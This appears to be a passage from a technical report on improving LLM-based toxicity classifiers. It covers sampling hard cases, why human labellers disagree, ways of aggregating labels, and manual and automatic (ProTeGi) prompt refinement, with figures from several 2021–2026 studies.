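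Ready-made collections serve a similar purpose. XSTest contains harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and ToxiGen contains both subtle attacks on groups and harmless mentions of them. In Hu's tests, even the models with a reasonable balance of errors wrongly flagged more content in XSTest than in a set of ordinary dialogues. But variants test only for failures that somebody has already thought of, and they may not resemble anything users write. People still need to check the variants' labels, because a small edit can make a comment's meaning unclear.

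### Does choosing comments beat picking them at random?

*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compares chosen comments with random ones, and human labels with model labels, in the same experiment. The comments are in German and come from the TikTok accounts of six political parties. The task was to detect hostility towards immigrants, which is hard to separate from criticism of immigration policy.

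After removing duplicates, empty comments and comments in other languages, Hakimi and colleagues had 277,902 comments. A Llama model then picked out the 25,974 about immigration. Six crowdworkers labelled 5,000 of these. At least three people labelled each of the 1,200 comments used for testing and tuning, and one person labelled each of the 3,800 used for training.

In a pilot, people had simply answered whether a comment was anti-immigrant, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.18. Hakimi and colleagues therefore replaced this with two questions:

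- Does the comment refer to immigrants, refugees, asylum seekers, foreigners or immigration policy?
- Does it portray these groups negatively, for instance through hostility, stereotypes or blame for social problems?

A comment counted as anti-immigrant only if both answers were yes. Agreement rose to between 0.43 and 0.49, though the researchers had also recruited new labellers. Replacing the single question with two also raised GPT-5.2's agreement with the human majority on the 1,200 comments from 77.3% to 84.4%, mostly because it wrongly flagged fewer comments. An operator could use the same technique in a prompt and then see which question causes a disagreement.

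The researchers trained four small language models as classifiers under seven conditions. In four of the conditions, they started with 30 labelled comments and added 50 in each of ten rounds, for a total of 530. The table shows results for one of the small models, ModernGBERT, with GPT-5.2 supplying the model labels.

| Source of labels | Comments | Number | Cost of labels | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
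| People | Random | 530 | $44 | 0.677 |
| People | Least certain | 530 | $44 | 0.703 |
| GPT-5.2 | Random | 530 | $0.57 | 0.699 |
| GPT-5.2 | Least certain | 530 | $0.57 | 0.714 |
| People | Full training set | 3,800 | $316 | 0.726 |
| GPT-5.2 | Full training set | 3,800 | $4 | 0.760 |
| GPT-5.2 | Everything except the 1,200 | 24,774 | about $29 | 0.771 |

Buying many cheap labels worked better than choosing a few comments carefully. Labelling almost everything with GPT-5.2 also gave better results than the 3,800 human labels on three of the four small models, at about a tenth of the cost. On the fourth, the human labels gave a higher macro F1 (0.740 against 0.718). Labels from Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, did about as well as the human labels.

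"Least certain" in the table refers to one of four selection methods:

- Entropy selects the comments whose predicted probability is closest to 50%.
- BALD runs the classifier ten times with random parts switched off and selects comments on which the runs give confident but conflicting answers.
- Core-Set ignores the predictions and selects comments that are least like those already in the training set.
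- BADGE looks for comments that would change the classifier most and that also differ from one another.

None of the methods for choosing comments reliably beat random selection. Entropy came closest. Averaged over the ten rounds, it scored higher than random selection in eight of the 12 combinations of small model and label source, tied in two and did worse in two. Its largest lead was 0.026. Core-Set did worse than random selection in all 12 combinations.

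This seems to contradict OpenAI's experience with its 2022 moderation classifier, which improved more with texts chosen by active learning than with random ones. The results probably differ because the target was much rarer in OpenAI's data. Hateful texts made up very little of OpenAI's traffic, so active learning helped by finding them. In the TikTok experiment, the topic filter had already singled out comments likely to be relevant, and about 22% of the test comments were anti-immigrant. Hakimi and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to unfiltered comments.

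The experiment also differs from prompt refinement in other ways. Hakimi and colleagues used the labels to train small classifiers, whereas an operator who refines a prompt needs a few informative mistakes and someone to work out their cause. They simulated the selection rounds by revealing labels they had already collected, so the labellers had no chance to learn or change their standards as they went. The results are therefore a reason to compare any selection method with random sampling, but they don't show that hard cases are useless for correcting prompts.

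Classifiers trained on labels from GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.5 tended to be more confident in their mistakes than those trained on human labels. With human labels, 2% to 14% of mistakes had a confidence above 90%, depending on the small model. The range was 11% to 30% with labels from GPT-5.2 and 21% to 39% with labels from Qwen3.5. If people review only uncertain verdicts, they will see a smaller share of the mistakes made by classifiers trained on model labels, even when those classifiers make fewer mistakes in total.

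Both language models also flagged far too many comments about border control. People judged 33% of 51 such comments to be anti-immigrant, while GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 flagged between 78% and 96%, depending on the model and settings. With the single question, many of the comments GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged were attacks on politicians or their decisions, such as "Who caused this in 2015?" The two-question prompt solved similar problems on other topics but not on this one. People found some of the comments hard too, but that doesn't explain why both models erred so heavily in the same direction.

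### Do models disagree where people do?

Split votes and disagreement between models may be better at finding comments that divide people. One reason to expect this comes from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which covers a range of text-labelling tasks. In the studies where people agreed with each other relatively well, agreement between 13 models and a human labeller averaged about 0.89 on texts that other people found clear and 0.66 on texts they found ambiguous.

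Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tested the idea on hate speech, aiming to identify the quarter of texts on which people disagreed most. They used 1,000 texts for testing and 200 for setting thresholds, all from a public collection of English texts that keeps each labeller's rating. GPT-5.4 Nano judged each text five times, giving a verdict and a justification each time. Each of the five prompts stressed a different concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law.

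Wawer and Chudziak's own method uses the justifications as well as the votes. Software turns each justification into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measures how similar the five are. People disagreed most about the 127 texts with similar justifications but different verdicts, where human disagreement averaged 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was lowest, at 0.34, for the 197 texts where at least four verdicts were the same but the justifications differed.

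| Signal | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence from one prompt | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Agreement across ten runs of one prompt | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Vote entropy across the five prompts | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Difference between justifications | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| Votes and justifications together | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Classifier trained on 200 other texts with human ratings | 0.73 | 0.56 |

All the signals did better than chance, but not by much. Vote entropy had an F1 of 0.50, while selecting every text would give 0.40, because a quarter of the texts are targets. The combined method did best of those that need no training on human ratings, and its lead over the difference between justifications was similar with two other models. The lead disappeared when all five prompts were the same, so it depended on asking the model to consider different points of view.

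Such prompts can also create too much disagreement. The votes split 3–2 on 762 of the 1,000 texts, more often than five coin tosses would. Sending every 3–2 split to people would save an operator little work, so there is good reason to rank the splits by another measure.

The test doesn't show that the signals find the classifier's errors, since people can disagree about a text that the classifier judges correctly. Wawer and Chudziak note that human disagreement can come from careless labelling or missing context as well as from different values. The models may have seen the texts in training, and the researchers didn't repeat the experiment to check how much the scores vary. Still, the test suggests that an operator looking for gaps in the guideline should vary the point of view in the prompt and read the justifications, which is more informative than repeating the same prompt.

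### Adding a random sample

Choosing comments by a single signal, such as split votes, can miss many errors. In the forum of 100,000 comments described earlier, the classifier makes 5,100 errors, nearly all of them false flags. Suppose that for 30% of these, or 1,530, every run of the classifier gives the same wrong answer. Sampling split votes can then find at most 3,570 errors. If the operator corrects all of those without causing new ones, no comment with split votes will be an error. The operator may then think the classifier is finished, although it still misjudges 1,530 comments, or one in 65.

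Combining signals helps if they miss different errors. Comparing models could reveal some of the unanimous errors, and appeals could reveal others. But each signal still misses some errors, and nobody can tell how many they all miss by looking only at the comments they select. When Najera and colleagues showed a human labeller all the labels their four models had proposed for 40 comments, the labeller often responded with an interpretation that none of the models had offered.

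A random sample has no such blind spot, because every comment has the same chance of being in it. In 200 random comments from the forum, people would find about ten errors on average. About three of those would be unanimous, and the chance of finding at least one unanimous error would be 95%. The operator can then check which of the errors each signal would have selected, to learn whether the signals are working. At the price Hakimi and colleagues paid, labelling the 200 comments would cost about $17 with one label each and about $50 with three.

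The classifier would already get roughly 190 of the 200 randomly sampled comments right, which is a good reason to make the random sample only one part of each round and spend the rest of the budget on hard cases, much as OpenAI did. The operator should record which source each comment came from, because a mixed pool needs weighting before it can give the classifier's true error rate.

A small random sample is also bad at finding toxic comments that the classifier missed. Only one in 500 of the forum's comments is such a miss, so a sample of 200 will usually contain none. Sampling only unflagged comments barely helps, since about one in 467 of those is toxic. To find misses, the operator needs either a much larger random sample or more targeted sources, such as user reports and variants of toxic comments that the classifier has missed before.

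## How reliable are human labels on the hardest comments?

Refinement depends on people correctly labelling comments that the classifier gets wrong, but people often disagree about hard comments. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) reports that the three crowdworkers who labelled each post in the HateXplain dataset disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had three people judge each of just under 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages. Chance-corrected agreement on whether a comment might be toxic averaged 0.42, and experts did not agree noticeably more than students. Neither collection consists only of hard cases, so agreement on hard comments alone is likely to be lower.

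### Why labellers disagree

Suppose one of three labellers marks the comment about the neighbour toxic. That person may have skimmed it and missed the quotation marks. The guideline may not cover quoted slurs. Or the labeller may have understood everything and think that repeating a slur is rude, whatever the purpose. A second look would correct the misreading, and a new rule would fill the gap in the guideline, but neither would change the labeller's opinion.

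Missing context also causes disagreement. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a reclaimed slur, which nobody can judge without knowing who wrote it. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between disagreement that shrinks when labellers get more context, expertise or time and disagreement that doesn't.

In *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023) studied why labellers disagree, using 2,574 English tweets on which at least one of five crowdworkers had disagreed with the others about whether the tweet was offensive. A trained linguist chose the most likely cause for each tweet. The linguist attributed 66% of the disagreements to differences of view, 20% to ambiguous wording such as sarcasm or reported speech, 14% to missing information, and only 12 tweets to carelessness.

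These figures probably understate slips and overstate differences of view. The dataset's creators had already excluded careless workers. A second linguist also checked 200 of the tweets, and her or his agreement with the first had a kappa of only 0.59. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that the scheme infers labellers' biases from the text, for instance from a divisive topic. The scheme also has no category for unclear guidelines, so disputes over swearing, as in "2nd wave about to be a bitch", count as differences of view, though a guideline could easily settle them.

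Schouten and colleagues had three labellers go back over 47 English comments, look at each other's answers, correct their own mistakes and explain the disagreements that remained. Mistakes explained the disagreement on 2% to 21% of the comments, depending on the question, and differences of interpretation explained it on at most about a fifth. Often the answers were compatible, as when one person named President Erdoğan as a comment's target and another named his government. But the exercise covered only comments that all three had already agreed were toxic, so it provides little evidence about disagreements over whether a comment is toxic.

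In HateXplain, labellers highlighted the words that led them to their answer. Muhumuza and colleagues looked at posts that divided people only over whether they were hateful or merely offensive. The words two labellers highlighted overlapped about as much when they chose different labels as when they agreed (an average of 0.59 against 0.57, on a scale from 0 to 1). This suggests that most of those who disagreed had read the post properly but drew the line between hateful and offensive in different places. It can't show whether a clearer guideline would have led them to agree.

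An operator can get better evidence by asking labellers to record the rule they used for each label, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends. If two labellers cite different rules, the rules may conflict. If they cite the same rule but give opposite labels, its wording may be vague. If a labeller can't cite any rule, that suggests a gap in the rules.

### Recording beliefs or enforcing a rule

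*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) argues that anyone who collects labels should choose between two aims. Descriptive labelling records what each labeller believes, so disagreement is part of the result. Prescriptive labelling asks every labeller to apply the one belief set out in the guideline, so disagreement is a fault to fix, caused either by someone misapplying the guideline or by the guideline being inadequate.

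They tested the difference by giving the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The detailed guideline made a large difference, while the short definition was no better than asking labellers for their opinions. This matters for prompted classifiers because their prompts sometimes define toxicity in a single sentence, and labellers given only that sentence will probably rely on their own views.

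However, the posts weren't selected for being hard, and even a detailed guideline can leave a lot of disagreement. Hakimi and colleagues note that low agreement is common under detailed guidelines for German hate speech. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually careful procedure for seven labelling tasks, none of them about toxicity. Ten professional labellers tried out each guideline on about 50 items, the researchers answered their questions and revised the guideline, and five of the ten then labelled each item. Chance-corrected agreement still ranged from 0.39 to 0.84 and was lowest on a task with only two possible answers.

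The operator of a refinement loop has to choose between the aims because they change the prompt to match the labels. Suppose the labellers give their own opinions, and the one who dislikes all quoted slurs labels the neighbour comment. The operator adds a rule against quoting slurs, then removes it in the next round when a more lenient person labels a similar comment. A forum that wants its classifier to apply a guideline therefore needs prescriptive labels. Descriptive labels are more useful earlier, when the forum is deciding what the guideline should say. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing a single belief can shut out minority views if marginalised people have no part in the choice.

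### Who the labellers are

Labellers' beliefs can strongly affect their labels. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, then asked about their attitudes. Five of the posts were hostile to Black people, including "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference". People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found these posts less offensive (a correlation of −0.51), as did conservatives (−0.37). People who thought hate speech does serious harm found them more offensive (0.45). Labellers' race mattered less, with average ratings of 3.85 out of 5 from Black participants and 3.59 from white ones.

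Conservatives and people with more racist beliefs were also more likely to rate harmless posts in African American English as toxic. Their labels would teach a classifier to miss attacks on Black users and to flag those users' ordinary speech. Sap and colleagues found a sign of this in Perspective API, whose scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs.

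A second study, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, was closer to ordinary labelling. The links between raters' beliefs and their ratings were in the same direction as in the first study but weaker, and politics no longer had a significant effect on ratings of anti-Black posts. Both studies asked raters for their opinions without defining toxicity, so they show how much labels can vary without a guideline. Röttger and colleagues cite earlier work in which more specific instructions reduced racial bias in labels but did not remove it.

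Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, re-analysed the labels from this second study and three other datasets, two of which concern conversations with chatbots. They looked for comments whose ratings split into opposing camps and tested whether the camps matched groups of labellers. Race was linked to such splits in every dataset except the one from Sap and colleagues, where gender was linked to them instead. The results for African American labellers were opposite in the two chatbot datasets. Identity affects labels, but these results are too inconsistent to predict how a particular group will judge a particular comment.

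In the two datasets with five or six labels per comment, some disagreements did not match any possible grouping of the labellers. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that reliably linking disagreements to groups of labellers takes up to 20 labellers per comment. At the price Hakimi and colleagues paid, 20 labels for each of 200 comments would cost about $330. Most operators will have to settle for recruiting varied labellers, without being able to tell which disagreements that variety explains.

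### Disagreement among Reddit moderators

Crowdworkers may know little about the forum whose comments they label, but moderators, who know it well, also disagree. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studies 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content, made over five years in 24 Reddit communities, many of them political, that publish their moderation logs. The decisions cover all kinds of rule-breaking, including trolling and publishing private information as well as hate speech and harassment.

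A case counted as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automatic, made opposite decisions on it. Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all decisions, which Alipour and colleagues describe as one case in seven. But each disputed case involves at least two decisions, so at most about 8% of the 3.7 million comments were disputed.

In many of these disputes, a person was correcting crude software. In 87% of them, a bot acted first and a person acted last, usually to restore something a word filter had removed. One filter removed a harmless joke because it contained "europoor". The same paper also reports that 54% of the disputed decisions involved no bot, which is hard to reconcile with the 87%, so it isn't clear how common disputes between people were.

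Alipour and colleagues then gave six language models a sample of the cases, along with each community's description and rules. The sample contained equal numbers of approvals and removals, so guessing would give a macro F1 of about 0.5.

| Type of case | Macro F1 of the six models |
|---|---|
| Undisputed, people only | 0.58–0.61 |
| Disputed, at least one bot | 0.56–0.60 |
| Disputed, people only | 0.39–0.52 |

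The models, which included GPT-5 Mini and Llama 70B, therefore did no better than chance on comments that had divided human moderators. Stronger models are now available, but Alipour and colleagues doubt that better models would be enough, because these cases are hard to judge from their text. Their measure of difficulty comes from a small trained classifier, so it doesn't prove that the text is uninformative. Still, the models were given only the comment, not the thread around it. For example, moderators removed "Glad to see we're on our way back up!" after a dispute, and nothing in the comment explains why.

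The low scores also reflect the labels. Alipour and colleagues treated the last decision as correct, but when two reasonable moderators disagree, chance may partly determine who acts last. Moderators who reversed a colleague had been in the role an average of 51 days longer than that colleague, which is only weak evidence that the reversal was right. An operator who used these decisions as corrections would risk teaching the classifier the outcomes of disagreements that could have gone either way.

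### How wrong labels corrupt the feedback

A refinement loop treats a comment as a mistake if the classifier's verdict differs from the human label. Some of these apparent mistakes are false, because the classifier was right and the label was wrong. Let e be the share of the pool that the classifier gets wrong and n the share of labels that are wrong, and suppose the two kinds of error are independent. With two possible verdicts, classifier and label differ only when exactly one of them is wrong:

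- The classifier is right and the label wrong on a share (1 − e)n of the pool.
- The classifier is wrong and the label right on a share e(1 − n).

The share of apparent mistakes that are false is therefore

(1 − e)n ÷ [(1 − e)n + e(1 − n)]

The table applies this to a pool of 200 comments in which 25% of the labels are wrong.

| | Classifier wrong on 40% | Classifier wrong on 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Real mistakes that the labels reveal | 60 | 15 |
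| Real mistakes that wrong labels hide | 20 | 5 |
| Correct verdicts that look like mistakes | 30 | 45 |
| Share of apparent mistakes that are false | 33% | 75% |

Human corrections become less reliable as the classifier improves, even though the labellers are as accurate as before. Once the classifier is as accurate as the labels, half of its apparent mistakes are labelling errors. If it improves further, most corrections would train it to repeat the labellers' errors.

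An error rate of 25% is plausible for a hard pool. When three labellers split 2–1 on a question with one right answer, at least one of the three labels is wrong. If three-quarters of the pool splits this way, at least 25% of all labels are wrong. Choosing comments well helps by keeping e high, but comments that confuse the classifier may also confuse people, which raises n.

The classifier and the human labellers may also tend to make mistakes on the same comments. Suppose the classifier is wrong on 10% of the pool, the labels are wrong on 25%, and both are wrong on 5%, perhaps because sarcasm misleads both. If the errors were independent, the overlap would be 2.5%. With the larger overlap, the share of wrong labels among those that disagree with the classifier rises from 75% to 80%, and half of the classifier's mistakes go undetected because the labels repeat them.

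The calculation also assumes that each comment has a correct label. Under the prescriptive aim, this is true only of comments that the guideline covers. The guideline needs a new rule for any other comment, so it makes little sense to count the classifier's label for that comment as a mistake.

### Adding labellers

The usual remedy for slips is to collect several labels per comment and take the majority. If each labeller is wrong 25% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of three is wrong 15.6% of the time and the majority of five 10.4%. To be stricter, the operator can accept a correction only if at least four of five labellers contradict the classifier, and leave closer votes undecided.

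| Labels per comment | False corrections, classifier wrong on 40% | False corrections, classifier wrong on 10% | Real mistakes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 33% | 75% | 75% |
| Three, majority | 22% | 63% | 84% |
| Five, majority | 15% | 51% | 90% |
| Five, at least four must agree | 4% | 18% | 63% |

When a classifier is right 90% of the time, half the corrections made by a majority vote of five labellers are false. A stricter rule, which corrects the classifier only when at least four of the five disagree with it, makes a far smaller share of false corrections. However, it misses more than a third of the classifier's real mistakes, and it can't settle the 35% of comments where the vote is 3–2. Ke and colleagues use an equivalent rule when they count a model's answer as right if it matches at least two of five labels.

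Assuming that labellers make errors independently is again optimistic. Suppose they are wrong 15% of the time on most comments but 65% of the time on one comment in five, perhaps because it contains a coded insult that few of them recognise. The average error rate is still 25%, but the majority of five is wrong 17% of the time, and adding more labellers barely helps. With the strict rule, 54% of corrections are false when the classifier is wrong on 10% of the pool, compared with 18% if errors were independent. Muhumuza and colleagues cite research suggesting that the majority can be systematically wrong when few labellers belong to the group that a comment targets. Recruiting labellers from that group might correct these errors, which voting can't.

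Operators can instead send comments with split votes to an expert, as Vidgen and colleagues and Goldzycher and colleagues did. This works well when labellers have slipped or misread the guidelines. Zhang and colleagues describe a study in which amateurs were more likely than experts to wrongly label posts as hate speech. But an expert who settles a real difference of view is only choosing a side, and comments that every labeller misjudges never reach the expert. If the expert writes down the reason for each decision, the operator can turn those reasons into rules.

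### Asking narrower questions

Changing the question may reduce disagreement more cheaply. Hakimi and colleagues, for example, asked two questions in place of one. But this doesn't always work. In *ToxiREX*, labellers answered a series of questions about what each comment implied, and they often agreed less on these than on toxicity. Average agreement was 0.36 on whom the implication was about and 0.03 on whether it was a stereotype. One reason is that each labeller first chose the comment's main implication, so they weren't always answering about the same one. Narrow questions should therefore refer to something that all the labellers can identify. For example, a question could ask whether the slur is inside quotation marks.

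Some distinctions are also unnecessary. For 43% of the disputed posts in HateXplain's test set, people disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or offensive. A forum that removes both kinds can merge the two labels, which eliminates those disputes. Muhumuza and colleagues suggest replacing the categories with a scale, such as 1 to 5, but they haven't tested whether people would agree more.

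### Weighting labellers by skill

A majority vote treats all labellers as equally accurate. The Dawid–Skene model, which the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979, estimates each labeller's accuracy without needing the correct labels. It typically starts by assuming that the majority is right. It then estimates how often each labeller flags toxic comments and how often each flags harmless ones, uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each comment is toxic, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

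Suppose one labeller flags 90% of toxic comments and 10% of harmless ones, while two others each flag 60% of toxic comments and 40% of harmless ones. The good labeller marks a comment harmless and the other two mark it toxic. If half the pool is toxic, the probability that this comment is toxic is

(0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) ÷ (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4) = 0.036 ÷ 0.180 = 20%

The model sides with the good labeller, although a majority vote would have called the comment toxic.

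This is a sensible way to handle slips, but it can do harm when labellers hold different views. The model treats every comment as having one true label and labellers' errors as independent. A labeller who recognises coded insults that the others miss will often be outvoted, and the model may rate this person as unreliable. *ARTICLE* (2024) avoids part of the problem by removing inconsistent labellers and then calculating separate labels for each political group. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos mention a newer statistical model, NUTMEG, designed to separate disagreement between groups from noise.

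The basic Dawid–Skene model also assumes that a labeller is equally skilled on all comments of the same class. *Soft-Label Integration for Robust Toxicity Classification*, by Cheng, Wu and colleagues, criticises other voting methods for making this assumption, because a person's cultural background may help with some texts and not with others. Their method learns how much to trust each labeller on each text, and classifiers trained with it were more accurate than those trained on majority votes. But it needs a separate set of texts with trusted labels (about 1,000 texts in one test), and such labels are scarce for hard comments.

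### Keeping the disagreement

The operator can also keep the votes as a proportion, called a soft label, so that a 2–1 vote for "toxic" becomes 67%. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes how researchers compare these proportions with a model's estimates by adding up the differences for each label. If 60% of labellers call a comment toxic and the model's estimate is 90%, the difference is 0.3 for "toxic" and 0.3 for "harmless", or 0.6 in total. For a prompted classifier, the estimate can come from repeated runs.

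Soft labels seem to affect a classifier's confidence more than its accuracy. Muhumuza and colleagues trained one BERT classifier on HateXplain's majority labels and another on the proportion of labellers who chose each label. Both got about 80% of undisputed posts right and 58% of disputed ones. On posts that labellers had split between hateful and offensive, average confidence in wrong answers was 71% for the classifier trained on majority labels and 65% for the one trained on proportions. A third classifier, which learned each labeller's habits separately, was less confident in these errors (50%) but also less accurate on disputed posts (55%). The test counted the majority label as correct, though, so representing the minority view could hardly improve a classifier's score.

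Soft labels based on three votes are as rough as estimates from a few model runs. They are also hard to use for correcting a prompt, because a rule usually has to either allow something or forbid it. An "undecided" label is easier to use. Sandri and colleagues mention a similar idea in sentiment analysis, where researchers put the tweets that labellers disagreed on, roughly 30% of the total, into a class called "complicated". On the forum, the operator could look through the undecided comments to find gaps in the guideline and have the classifier output "unsure" for those that no rule can settle.

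An "undecided" category may end up being used for every difficult comment. The classifier would then get corrections only on comments that people find easy, and moderators would have to deal with the rest. Discarding disputed comments would be worse. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found that they still help to train offensive-language classifiers, so their labels are not just noise.

### The strain on labellers

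Reading abuse for hours is distressing, and many of these remedies require more people to do it. With five labels per comment, five people read every slur. Recruiting labellers from the groups under attack may produce better labels, but those labellers then have to read threats and insults aimed at them. Muhumuza and colleagues say that such work should be voluntary and properly paid, with clear warnings and mental-health support. Schouten and colleagues let their student labellers stop whenever the material became too much. Volunteer moderators have less protection, and Alipour and colleagues cite research on burnout among them.

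Strain probably also makes the labels worse, since tired people make more mistakes. One way to reduce the load is to collect one label per comment and ask for more only where that label contradicts the classifier. In the pool of 200 where the classifier is wrong on 10%, this means relabelling 60 comments instead of all 200. It would still miss the five classifier mistakes that wrong labels hid, so it makes sense to relabel a few of the other comments too.

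## How are labelled mistakes turned into a better prompt?

Once people have labelled the hard pool, the operator can list the comments where the classifier's verdict differs from the label. Telling the model that the comment about the neighbour is harmless would correct that verdict but do little for the next user who quotes a slur. A useful correction also has to cover unlabelled comments, which requires working out what the mistakes have in common and describing it. The operator can do this alone, share the work with a model, or leave it to the model entirely.

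### Editing by hand

OpenAI's *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (2023) describes the manual approach. Policy experts write a guideline, pick a small number of examples and label them. GPT-4 then uses the guideline to label the same examples, without seeing the experts' labels. Where the labels differ, the experts ask GPT-4 for its reasons, look for ambiguous wording in the guideline and clarify it. They then have GPT-4 label the examples again, and repeat these steps until they are satisfied.

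Asking the model for its reasons helps because similar mistakes can need different corrections. If it flagged the neighbour comment because, by its account, the guideline defines slurs as toxic, the guideline needs a rule about quotation. If its reason is that "Funny guy" praises the neighbour, it has missed the sarcasm, and a rule about quotation may not help. A model can be wrong about what caused its verdict, so the operator should treat its reasons as guesses and check whether the new wording changes the verdict on similar comments.

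OpenAI says the procedure shortens policy development from months to hours. The experts look at their examples while rewriting the guideline, so the final test needs a separate gold set.

Careful manual editing doesn't guarantee a good classifier. In *Real-Time Toxicity Filtering for Open-Source Code Reviews* (2026), Anindya, Biswas and colleagues refined a prompt for sorting programmers' comments on each other's code into 11 kinds of toxicity. They did this in five stages and tested each version on a validation set. With the final prompt, the best model they tried, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a macro F1 of only 0.42. It recognised profanity well but had trouble with vaguer categories. Sorting comments into 11 overlapping categories is much harder than answering a yes-or-no question, and newer models would probably do better.

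Experts may also write definitions that are too short for a model. For *Tell Me What You Know About Sexism* (Reuver, Sen and colleagues, 2025), nine researchers who study sexism each wrote one definition alone, chose another from a chatbot's suggestions, and made a third by editing the chatbot's text. GPT-4o then used each definition to classify 2,500 texts from five datasets.

| Definition | Average length in tokens | Average macro F1 |
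|---|---|---|
| Written by the expert | 34 | 0.532 |
| Written by the chatbot | 120 | 0.765 |
| Chatbot's text edited by the expert | 111 | 0.762 |

The size of the gap depended on the dataset. On one, all three kinds of definition scored between 0.81 and 0.83, while on a set of Reddit posts the experts' definitions scored 0.40 and the chatbot's 0.62. The experts may have had a different idea of sexism from the people who labelled the posts, so an operator with a guideline to enforce can't simply adopt whichever definition scores best on someone else's data. But the results suggest that the operator could have a model expand a short draft, then check that each addition is one they want.

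### Having a model find the cause

With hundreds of mistakes to explain, an operator may prefer to automate the work. A well-known method is ProTeGi, short for Prompt Optimization with Textual Gradients, which Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*. It starts with a prompt and a set of labelled texts, then repeats these steps:

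1. Run the prompt on a random batch of 64 texts and collect the errors.
2. Show a model the prompt and four of the errors, and ask for four reasons why the prompt could have failed on them.
3. For each reason, have the model rewrite the prompt to fix the problem.
4. Have the model paraphrase each rewrite twice.
5. Test the new prompts on labelled texts and keep the best four for the next round.

Pryzant and colleagues call each reason a textual gradient. In ordinary training, a gradient shows how changing a model's weights would increase its errors, and the training procedure changes the weights the opposite way. Likewise, in ProTeGi, the reason describes what is wrong with the prompt, and the rewrite is meant to correct it. The comparison is loose, because a real gradient is calculated mathematically, while a textual one is a model's guess.

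Keeping four prompts instead of one is called beam search. It helps when the second-best rewrite now leads to a better one later. In a test that gave each method the same number of model calls, beam search reached an F1 of 0.85 at detecting jailbreaks (attempts to make a chatbot break its rules), compared with 0.82 for following a single prompt and 0.80 for generating all the candidates at once.

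The number of candidates grows quickly. One group of four errors produces four reasons and 12 new prompts (four rewrites and eight paraphrases). ProTeGi keeps a random eight from each parent prompt, so four parents give 32 candidates. Testing each on 50 texts would take 1,600 model calls, many of them on prompts that are obviously bad.

To avoid this waste, ProTeGi uses a bandit rule, named after the problem of choosing between slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts. The rule repeatedly picks the prompt with the highest value of

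average score so far + c × √(ln t ÷ n)

and tests it on a few more texts. Here n is the number of texts that the prompt has already been through, t is the number of rounds of testing so far, and c is a constant, which Pryzant and colleagues set to 2. The second term is large for prompts with few tests, so the rule gives them a chance before rejecting them. Suppose that after 20 rounds, one prompt averages 0.80 on 40 texts and another averages 0.75 on 10. Their values are 1.35 and 1.84, so the second prompt gets the next test. With an average of 50 tests per candidate, this rule led to an F1 of 0.85 on jailbreaks, compared with 0.77 for testing every candidate equally often.

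### How well ProTeGi works

Pryzant and colleagues ran six rounds of ProTeGi with GPT-3.5 on four tasks: detecting hate speech in English comments, sarcasm in Arabic tweets, lies in political statements, and jailbreaks. For each task they used 50 texts for development and 150 for testing, and averaged the results of three runs. The starting prompts were quick drafts by engineers. ProTeGi improved on them by 15.3% on average.

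Much of this gain didn't depend on analysing errors. ProTeGi scored 3.9% higher than a search that only paraphrased the prompt and kept the best versions, which implies that this simpler search gained about 11%. The reported scores are somewhat inflated, because Pryzant and colleagues took the best test result among the four final prompts, whereas an operator must choose one without seeing test results.

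Scores peaked after about three rounds on every task. More rounds can fit the prompt to quirks of the labelled texts, or produce only small variations on one wording. The published algorithm discards the parent prompts after each round, even if none of the new ones is better, so it makes sense to keep the old prompt in the comparison.

Hate speech scores barely changed between rounds. In a separate test with 12 runs, ProTeGi reached 95% accuracy on hate speech, and paraphrasing alone reached 94%. Pryzant and colleagues suggest that the original prompt already suited the task. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the method can fix a toxicity classifier's hardest mistakes.

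One published example shows how the method can go wrong on such a mistake. The starting prompt was "Is the following text hate speech?" The model classified as hate speech a comment that complained about the maximum prison sentence in a New Zealand case and asked whether the reason was that Muslim lives don't matter. The human label was not hate speech. The model's explanation for the error was that the prompt assumed hate speech would be explicit, while this comment was sarcastic and indirect. The rewritten prompt asked whether the text targets a group based on religion, gender or other personal characteristics.

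This rewrite ignores the stated reason and, as Pryzant and colleagues point out, redefines hate speech using what the model already knows. It doesn't mention hostility, so a model could label an advertisement for Muslim women as hate speech. A better correction would have said that defending a group is not hate speech.

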